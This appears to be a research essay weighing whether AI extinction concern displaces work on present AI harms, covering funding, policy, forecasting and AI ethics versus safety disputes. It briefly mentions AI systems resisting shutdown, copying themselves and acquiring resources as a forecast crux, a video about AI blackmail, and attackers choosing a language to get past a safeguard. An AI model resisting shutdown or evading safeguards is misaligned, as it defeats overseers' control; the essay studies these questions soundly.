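The experiments don't test several ways distraction could happen. Participants could rate every harm highly, but the distraction claim is about limited attention. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings, which force a choice, in the first two experiments, but their main test relies on the ratings. The experiments also added headlines without removing any. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about bias, and its readers may then worry less about bias because they never heard about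 it. Participants answered after only one short exposure. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Many people now get far more exposure than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a campaign by AI safety groups to reach the public through online video. One paid collaboration brought the nonprofit ControlAI 1.6 million views. Another video, by an independent YouTuber, got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". We can't infer from Hoes and Gilardi's results what months of such exposure would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, suggests that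 such descriptions make speculative dangers more vivid, but says more evidence is needed on whether they distract anyone.

So far, though, extinction doesn't seem to worry the public much. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank it lowest among their concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with Seismic, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The distraction claim is therefore probably wrong about what most individuals worry about.

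### Money and research effort

AI safety can receive more money without taking any from work on present harms. Concern about extinction displaces that work if it leaves the work with less money than it would otherwise have got. Suppose funders would have given fairness research $120 million this year, but gave it $100 million because some of them had become worried about extinction. Fairness research would have lost $20 million, even if its funding had risen from $80 million the year before.

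Good evidence of displacement would be a foundation closing a fairness programme to fund work on catastrophe, or researchers switching to that work because grants were available for it.

In late 2023, Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked for signs that concern about extinction was drawing attention from present harms. He compared policies, web searches, social media followers and grants from before and after extinction risk became prominent that spring, and also looked for parallels in environmentalism. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two. Its funding for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years, granted in 2021, to $1.33 million over three, or from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ten foundations then announced more than $200 million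 for work on present harms.

The search data gave weaker evidence. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald warned that his model probably omitted other causes, and people search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some 2023 grants may reflect earlier decisions. The comparison makes an immediate collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, but it couldn't detect a gradual decline.

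Since then, funding for AI safety has grown sharply. Transformer's count of more than $205 million from Coefficient Giving for "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024 is now out of date. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The commitments for 2024 and 2025 nearly equal micheljusten's total for the whole period since 2016, so the two counts must include different grants.

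The closest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in October 2025. It will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation. That averages $100 million a year, and not all of it will go to research. Causeartist (2026) reports that nine organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, each received $500,000 from its pooled fund. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, 320 times the size of each of those grants, and went to a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

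Because the budgets are so unequal, a small diversion could greatly reduce the money for work on present harms. Coefficient Giving's commitments will rise by about $650 million this year. If just 5% of that increase would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, the loss would be about $32 million, nearly a third of Humanity AI's average yearly spending. But nothing suggests that the money would have gone to that work. Coefficient Giving's other causes include biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, and it is increasing its spending on those too.

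It is more plausible that concern about extinction draws researchers away from present harms than that it draws grants away. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented staff, and those salaries may attract young researchers who could work on either subject. Applications to MATS, which trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Silva found that safety had overtaken ethics as a share of conference papers. None of this shows how many people would otherwise have studied fairness. Someone could find out by using the publication records that Roytburg and Miller collected to count the researchers who moved from one subject to the other.

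Companies might also move staff between work on extinction risk and work on present harms. Lazar and Nelson noted cuts to "trust and safety" teams, which come closest to a direct case of displacement, but the companies might have made those cuts anyway. In philanthropy, the evidence shows a very large funding gap but no clear case of one cause taking money from the other.

### The policy agenda before 2025

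Governments kept working on present harms when extinction first became a political subject. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that he objected partly because the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive.

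Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter for ignoring "the real risks", later said publicly that he had been wrong to think concern about extinction distracts from present harms. He thought the evidence was against that view for policy as well as for individual opinion, because the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

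Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, disagree. They argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Three changes since the start of 2025 are relevant to this argument.

### The UK institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the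 start.

The institute ruled out a focus on bias but kept the risk of losing control of AI, which seems to be what the distraction claim predicts. Ten days later, the government said in a statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

But the institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on crime, including AI-generated images of child abuse, which are already harming people. The government was separating security from fairness, and both involve present harms. It gave national security, crime and economic growth as its reasons for the change, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day.

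The agency's critics mostly noticed its turn towards security. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, as "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security. Security politics explains the change better than fear of extinction does.

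### The American instructions

The Trump administration turned against the terms that both communities used. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the US AI Safety Institute faced deep cuts, soon after Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation. In early March the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, sent a revised agreement to the companies, universities and other groups that worked with it.

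*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners. NIST now wanted them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", a phrase from the president's January executive order. Biometric Update also links the change to the administration's policy.

FedScoop reports that the administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like the British, it dropped "safety" from the name. Some safety work has since returned as security work. In 2026 NIST announced that it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

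Both concerns lost political priority here, so neither can have gained much at the other's expense. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggests a less direct way one could have hurt the other. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going into opposing AI camps has polarised the field. Policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, she said, and this weakens their response when civil rights need more attention.

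Concern about extinction could harm work on fairness in this way without distracting anyone. But the hostility could also have spread the other way, from fairness to anything called "safety". The January order already contained attacks on "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", which slightly favours the second explanation.

### Bias in the *International AI Safety Report*

The strongest case of displacement is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 report had a section on bias, including research showing that a model can give biased answers depending on the dialect a user writes in.

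The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dropped the section. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright.

In this case, concern about frontier AI did reduce the space given to bias in a document written for policymakers. But the 2026 edition also covers scams, sexual images made without consent, and effects on jobs, so extinction didn't simply replace present harms. The AI safety community didn't make the change alone, either. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group, and Narayanan and Alondra Nelson were senior advisers, though any of them may have disagreed with the narrower scope.

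Politics may also have played a part. The renamed UK institute helps run the report's secretariat, and its remit had excluded bias since the previous year. But the writers, who had full discretion over the content, say they made the change to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel.

According to Phillips, that panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The United Nations announced that the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven subjects, one of which is human rights, information and democracy. Coverage of bias may therefore have moved to another document rather than dropped off the international agenda. How much knowledge is lost in the move depends on whether the panel examines bias as closely as the 2025 edition did, and whether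 the officials who read about frontier risks also read the panel's work.

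## Did mutual dismissal make either community's risk judgments worse?

Each community could misjudge risks by refusing to consider what the other knows, even if neither takes money or attention from the other. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people who discount evidence because of who reports it can hold a false belief indefinitely. To establish that this happened here, one would have to show that researchers dismissed each other, that they misjudged risks, and that the dismissal was part of the reason.

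### What they said about each other

Critics of AI safety have often attacked its motives. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres presented concern about existential risk as a "secular religion" that serves the social preferences of elites. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

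Two months later Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google staff against a military drone contract before she left the company. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she interpreted Hinton's warnings as a rich man's fear that men like him would stop being the most powerful entities in the world. She also complained that he hadn't supported colleagues who took risks to challenge Google, which upset Mitchell too, according to Fortune (2023). The complaint may be fair, but whether Hinton supported his colleagues is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

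Some people on the safety side also questioned ethics researchers' motives, and Bristow and colleagues report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that they treated these researchers' concerns as arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues".

Each side has dismissed the other's concerns. According to Whittaker's interviewer, Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker called the danger he described "largely kind of made up". The researchers who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper had already written that nobody should focus on "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, quoted the passage.

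Attacks on competence are less clearly divided between the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that some people dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical". But some of the harshest judgments of AI safety came from machine learning academics who didn't necessarily work on ethics. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of AI safety as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong led established researchers to think its members were very confident and knew very little.

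Not all of this is dismissal. Tegmark's claim that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct is a judgment about stakes that he could apply to any issue. Whittaker gave reasons as well as motives. She saw no evidence that models are conscious, and she said that people can still unplug the servers. Consciousness was a natural topic because the interviewer had asked whether AI would "come to life", but the argument that AI's capabilities make it risky doesn't depend on it. Unplugging the servers is a real objection, but Whittaker didn't address safety researchers' reply that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

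In these examples, critics from the ethics side more often gave a speaker's wealth, ideology or associates as a reason for doubt, while people on the safety side more often called the other subject minor, which may reflect different priorities rather than dismissal. But a few quotations from prominent people, mostly from the spring of 2023, can't show how common either attitude was, and one of those people, Hinton, had spent his career on neural networks rather than on safety. A safety researcher who thinks fairness research is worthless can also more easily leave it uncited than say so in public.

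### How much do sceptics know?

People can seem to dismiss an argument they have never heard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, conducted to see whether people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe know the arguments that it could. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

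Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field drew from 42 interviews with AI researchers.

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned.

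Many respondents didn't know the safety community's basic ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The survey's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 58% and 23%.

People who knew AI safety ideas were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Knowing about instrumental convergence was weakly and negatively correlated with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23), and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

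Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity fits the reverse explanation just as well. People who think powerful AI is far away have little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety, which people who are already worried pick up by reading about it.

The correlation may also come largely from the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried because both come with the job. Suppose that they are a share $p$ of the sample, and that familiarity and opinion are unrelated within each group. The correlation between the two across the whole sample is then

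$$r=p(1-p)\,d_1 d_2$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between safety researchers and everyone else in familiarity and in opinion, measured in standard deviations. Safety researchers were 9.3% of the sample. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample, which makes $d_2$ about −1.45. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, they would produce a correlation of −0.18 by themselves. At 1.9 standard deviations they would produce all of it. The published averages suggest that only seven safety researchers answered these questions.

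An experiment in the survey could have separated the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of three warnings about technology or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance causes scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the *Wired* article. The changes were small and not statistically significant. But the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

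The survey also provides little evidence about the AI ethics community, because Field recruited machine learning researchers in general and didn't ask them about ideas from fairness research. A matching survey could ask safety researchers whether they know what construct validity is, or why a risk score can be equally reliable for two groups and still have unequal error rates. If those who knew more took present harms more seriously, it would again be unclear whether their concern was the cause of their reading or its result.

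Dismissal can also distort surveys by keeping people out of them. In a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the median would still be 5% even if those who dropped out were the least concerned. But this doesn't account for people like Dietterich who never began. If many sceptics refused for his reason, the survey makes experts look more worried than they are.

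### Which judgments can anyone check?

Nobody can check a probability of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating one and no history of similar events. Field cites estimates from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Waiting to see what happens wouldn't help much either. If one person gives a 10% chance of extinction this century, another gives 1%, and humanity survives, the odds that the first person was right fall by only about 9% ($0.90/0.99\approx0.91$).

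Researchers can audit harms that are already happening, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*. Hinton didn't dispute any such measurement in his remark about Gebru.

Forecasts of AI progress are the part of the argument about future risk that people can score. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

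| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

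Events that well-calibrated forecasters call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time. All four of these happened, but they all depended on how fast language models would improve, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Most people in this tournament would have been more accurate if they had extrapolated instead of relying on their own judgment. One of Field's respondents had objected to a text that extrapolated from a graph, saying that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows this can't be done.

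Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, so neither community can use these results as evidence for its view of extinction risk.

Forecasts made in 2026 were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had nearly reached the year-end forecasts before the survey closed.

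Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. But AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had been more accurate, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

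The best-known forecast from the safety community, a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, at first erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. Then progress sped up. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they published errors in both directions, which counts against the idea that the safety community simply exaggerates.

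These results make it harder to blame dismissal for the AI ethics community's mistakes. In 2023 the "stochastic parrots" authors misjudged where the technology was heading. Superforecasters did too, although they had no part in the quarrel and had joined a tournament in which people tried to persuade each other. Dismissal would have made ethics researchers' judgments worse only if they were further off than superforecasters or slower to change their minds. Superforecasters did change theirs, raising their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, about twice as much as experts did. The published results don't show AI ethics researchers separately, so we can't compare the two groups.

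### Other reasons to disagree

Values explain some of the disagreement. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, since it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, and the ethics agenda as giving priority to people who are already badly off. These values could lead two researchers to choose different work even if they agreed on every probability, but the two communities also disagree about probabilities. Safety researchers tend to think that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues consider this one of the root differences between the two communities.

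Employers can distort what researchers say without changing what they think. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. Incentives are a tempting explanation because they can fit almost any statement about risk. A company may gain from making its product sound dangerously powerful or from making it sound harmless. Anyone who blames incentives should therefore say in advance whether they expect them to lead people to overstate or understate the risk.

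Politics can produce something much like dismissal. Bristow and colleagues warn about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions come to align with opposing camps. People then meet fewer "surprising validators", members of their own side who vouch for the other side's claims. A researcher on the left might reject extinction risk because she associates it with billionaires, and a libertarian might reject research on bias because he associates it with the left. Both would be discounting evidence because of who they associate it with, not because of the research community that produced it.

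Finally, people may want different amounts of evidence before they act. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most machine learning researchers assume by default that AI will turn out well, without being confident of it, and see no need to change anything until the evidence against this is overwhelming. Such a researcher could put the chance of disaster at 10% and still ignore it. Field uses a related distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach that starts from present systems and a philosophical approach that reasons about very advanced ones. An engineer who rejects all arguments about systems that don't exist yet is applying a strict standard of evidence, rather than dismissing safety researchers in particular.

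An experiment could help separate these causes. Experimenters would give researchers the same short study, but randomly vary the names and affiliations on it so that it seemed to come from either FAccT or an AI safety laboratory. The researchers would then rate how good the evidence was, how probable the conclusion was and how much it mattered.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the label | Other signs to look for |
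| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal | The evidence gets a lower rating when it seems to come from the other community | Researchers accept equally weak evidence from their own side |
| Different values | None on ratings of evidence or probability | People who agree on probabilities disagree about importance |
| Employers' incentives | Little, if the answers are anonymous | Public statements differ from private ones, and change when people change jobs |
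| Political sorting | The rating depends on the authors' apparent politics | Opinions differ by politics within each community |
| Different evidence standards | None | Researchers also reject speculative arguments from their own side |

A lower rating for the other community's work could still be reasonable if that community's earlier work was unreliable. The experimenters could reduce this problem by supplying the data and code, so that participants could check the work themselves. They should also ask what participants already know, because someone who misunderstands an argument may rate it low whatever its label.

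### The AI ethics community's judgments

Dismissal probably made some prominent AI ethics researchers worse at judging risks from capable systems. Several of them answered the argument that capability creates risk by pointing to ideology, privilege or hype, and Bender and Hanna were still blaming hype in 2025. If these researchers had judged the argument separately from the people making it, they would have had a reason to study AI agents sooner.

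No one knows how much difference this made. Superforecasters also underestimated AI, so these researchers might have done so even if they had been on good terms with the safety community. They might also have considered the argument and rejected it because they wanted stronger evidence. Some ethics researchers did take up the argument, including Chan and colleagues at FAccT in 2023.

Ethics researchers' judgments about present harms don't seem to have suffered, because auditing a face classifier or a benefits system doesn't require a view about superintelligence. Doubts about AI hype have also proved more accurate about the economy than about what models can do, since large effects on employment haven't appeared yet.

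### The AI safety community's judgments

There is less evidence that safety researchers' judgments suffered because they dismissed ethics research. They have been among the better forecasters of AI's capabilities, which ethics research would have done little to help them predict. Their errors have mostly concerned people and institutions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the predictions for 2026 made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, reasoning in written notes and then agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI systems that would shift people's political views, and an internet split into ideological zones, but none of these happened to the extent he feared.

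Scholars who study how people use technology might have made him more cautious. But politics is harder to predict than benchmark scores. Bender and colleagues also warned in 2021 that extremists could use synthetic text to recruit people, so reading more AI ethics research might have strengthened his mistaken forecast about propaganda.

Safety researchers overlooked useful work on how people supervise machines and on whether a test measures what its name suggests. They may have dismissed that work or never come across it. The papers that omit it don't give a reason, so the evidence neither shows nor rules out that dismissal made this community's risk judgments worse. It is impossible to judge whether dismissal distorted the community's estimates of the probability of extinction, because nobody knows the correct values.

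The safety community may have lost more because other researchers dismissed it. According to Transformer, the forum LessWrong has in the past endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". The academics best placed to challenge these claims often took them as a sign that the forum wasn't worth reading. That may have saved them time, but it meant that mostly people who already found the claims plausible were judging them.

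## What would closer contact repair, and what could it cost?

If researchers misjudge arguments because they have never properly heard them, talking to the other side should help. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the nearest thing to an experiment on this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

### Eight weeks of arguing about extinction

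The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The other 11 were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament.

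The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each was supposed to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

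| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
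| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap in the main forecast barely closed, and arguments explain little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the political response to GPT-4, which had just come out. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they didn't clearly move towards the other side. The study also had no control group to show how much people would have changed their minds anyway.

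The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each listed the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, but ignorance of the arguments can't easily explain a disagreement this large.

### Why they still disagreed

The two groups disagreed partly about speed. Both expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take much longer to gain physical abilities, spread through the economy and overtake people in everything that matters. They also doubted that an AI system would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

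The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics distrusted theories with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they asked how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and asked how many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

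The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents.

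Such a small figure is partly a matter of logic. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the crux event, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(U\mid\neg C)$$

Neither a concerned forecaster nor a sceptic can expect to be converted, however open-minded they are. A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the probability of the catastrophe at 30% and of the crux event at 55%. Riley's forecast would rise to 35% if the event happened and fall to about 24% if it didn't, and these average 30% when weighted by their probabilities. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

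Most tellingly, seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their forecasts at all if alignment researchers became much less worried about AI. Among the questions that would settle by 2030, the median sceptic would learn most from whether other superforecasters had changed their minds. One sceptic said it would depend on why the alignment researchers had changed theirs, which is reasonable. But people who ask one group for reasons and accept another group's change of opinion as evidence are giving testimony less weight because of who it comes from. Superforecasters' record has earned them some trust, though on AI progress the 2022 tournament's superforecasters did worse than its experts.

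Some sceptics might learn more from events than from further discussion. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views, and the AISI incident of July 2026 is much closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views change as they predicted.

Scholars in other adversarial collaborations report more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. One said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Those scholars had new data, while the forecasters mostly had each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asks whether more time, background research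 and in-person meetings would help, but a shared experiment might help more.

The sceptics were mostly not AI ethics scholars, so the project provides little direct evidence about contact between the two communities. An ethics scholar might have objected to the question, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not have qualified if the survivors rebuilt. The sceptics were more worried than the other group about misuse and human well-being.

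### Working on problems before joining communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions and show who gets to decide what counts as serious work, but it often turns into personal attacks that put newcomers off. In disengagement, people avoid the disagreement, for example by saying they just want to do the technical work. This prevents open conflict but leaves caricatures of both sides unchallenged.

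Compartmentalised coexistence looks friendlier. The communities share a conference but sit on separate panels, or share a project in which one team handles fairness and another handles alignment. Nobody asks how the two parts interact. In critical bridging, the communities work together where it is useful and say openly where they disagree. Researchers might attack the same system with both communities' methods, or design an evaluation together. The forecasters' adversarial collaboration was an example of this, although it involved different groups.

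People could try to connect AI ethics and AI safety through their communities, their worldviews or the problems they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start with problems, and expect shared work to bring the communities closer afterwards. The two literatures overlap on seven kinds of risk, which is some evidence that suitable problems exist, but there is less evidence that working on them together would improve relations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside communities and worldviews partly because studying them would take sociological research they hadn't done.

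The best argument for starting with problems is that each side has something the other needs. Suppose a safeguard against dangerous requests fails on 1% of attempts in English and 20% in another language. If 95% of the test attempts are in English and the rest are in the other language, the overall failure rate is 1.95%, which may look acceptable. A fairness researcher would break the figure down by language, as *Gender Shades* did with skin type and gender, to see which users the safeguard serves badly. A safety researcher would add that an attacker can choose the language, so the rate to worry about is 20%. They could do this study together without agreeing about the risk of human extinction, and the result would matter to both.

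### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a different kind of cooperation in 2021, based on the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who can't settle a deep disagreement may still agree on what to do, and sometimes they need to act before they could settle it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, because its supporters disagreed deeply about where rights come from.

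Stix and Maas thought both AI communities could support, for example, rules on military AI or on publishing research that others might misuse. One side might want to prevent voter manipulation because it harms democracy now, and the other because a group that could control what people believe might entrench its values permanently.

The forecasting project gives this idea some support. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Two people with forecasts this far apart don't need to agree on the risk before supporting the same safeguard.

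Stix and Maas also argued that unity helps researchers influence policy. They contrasted a public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for genetic engineering, and with the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The cases are suggestive, but three selected examples can't establish that unity caused the different outcomes.

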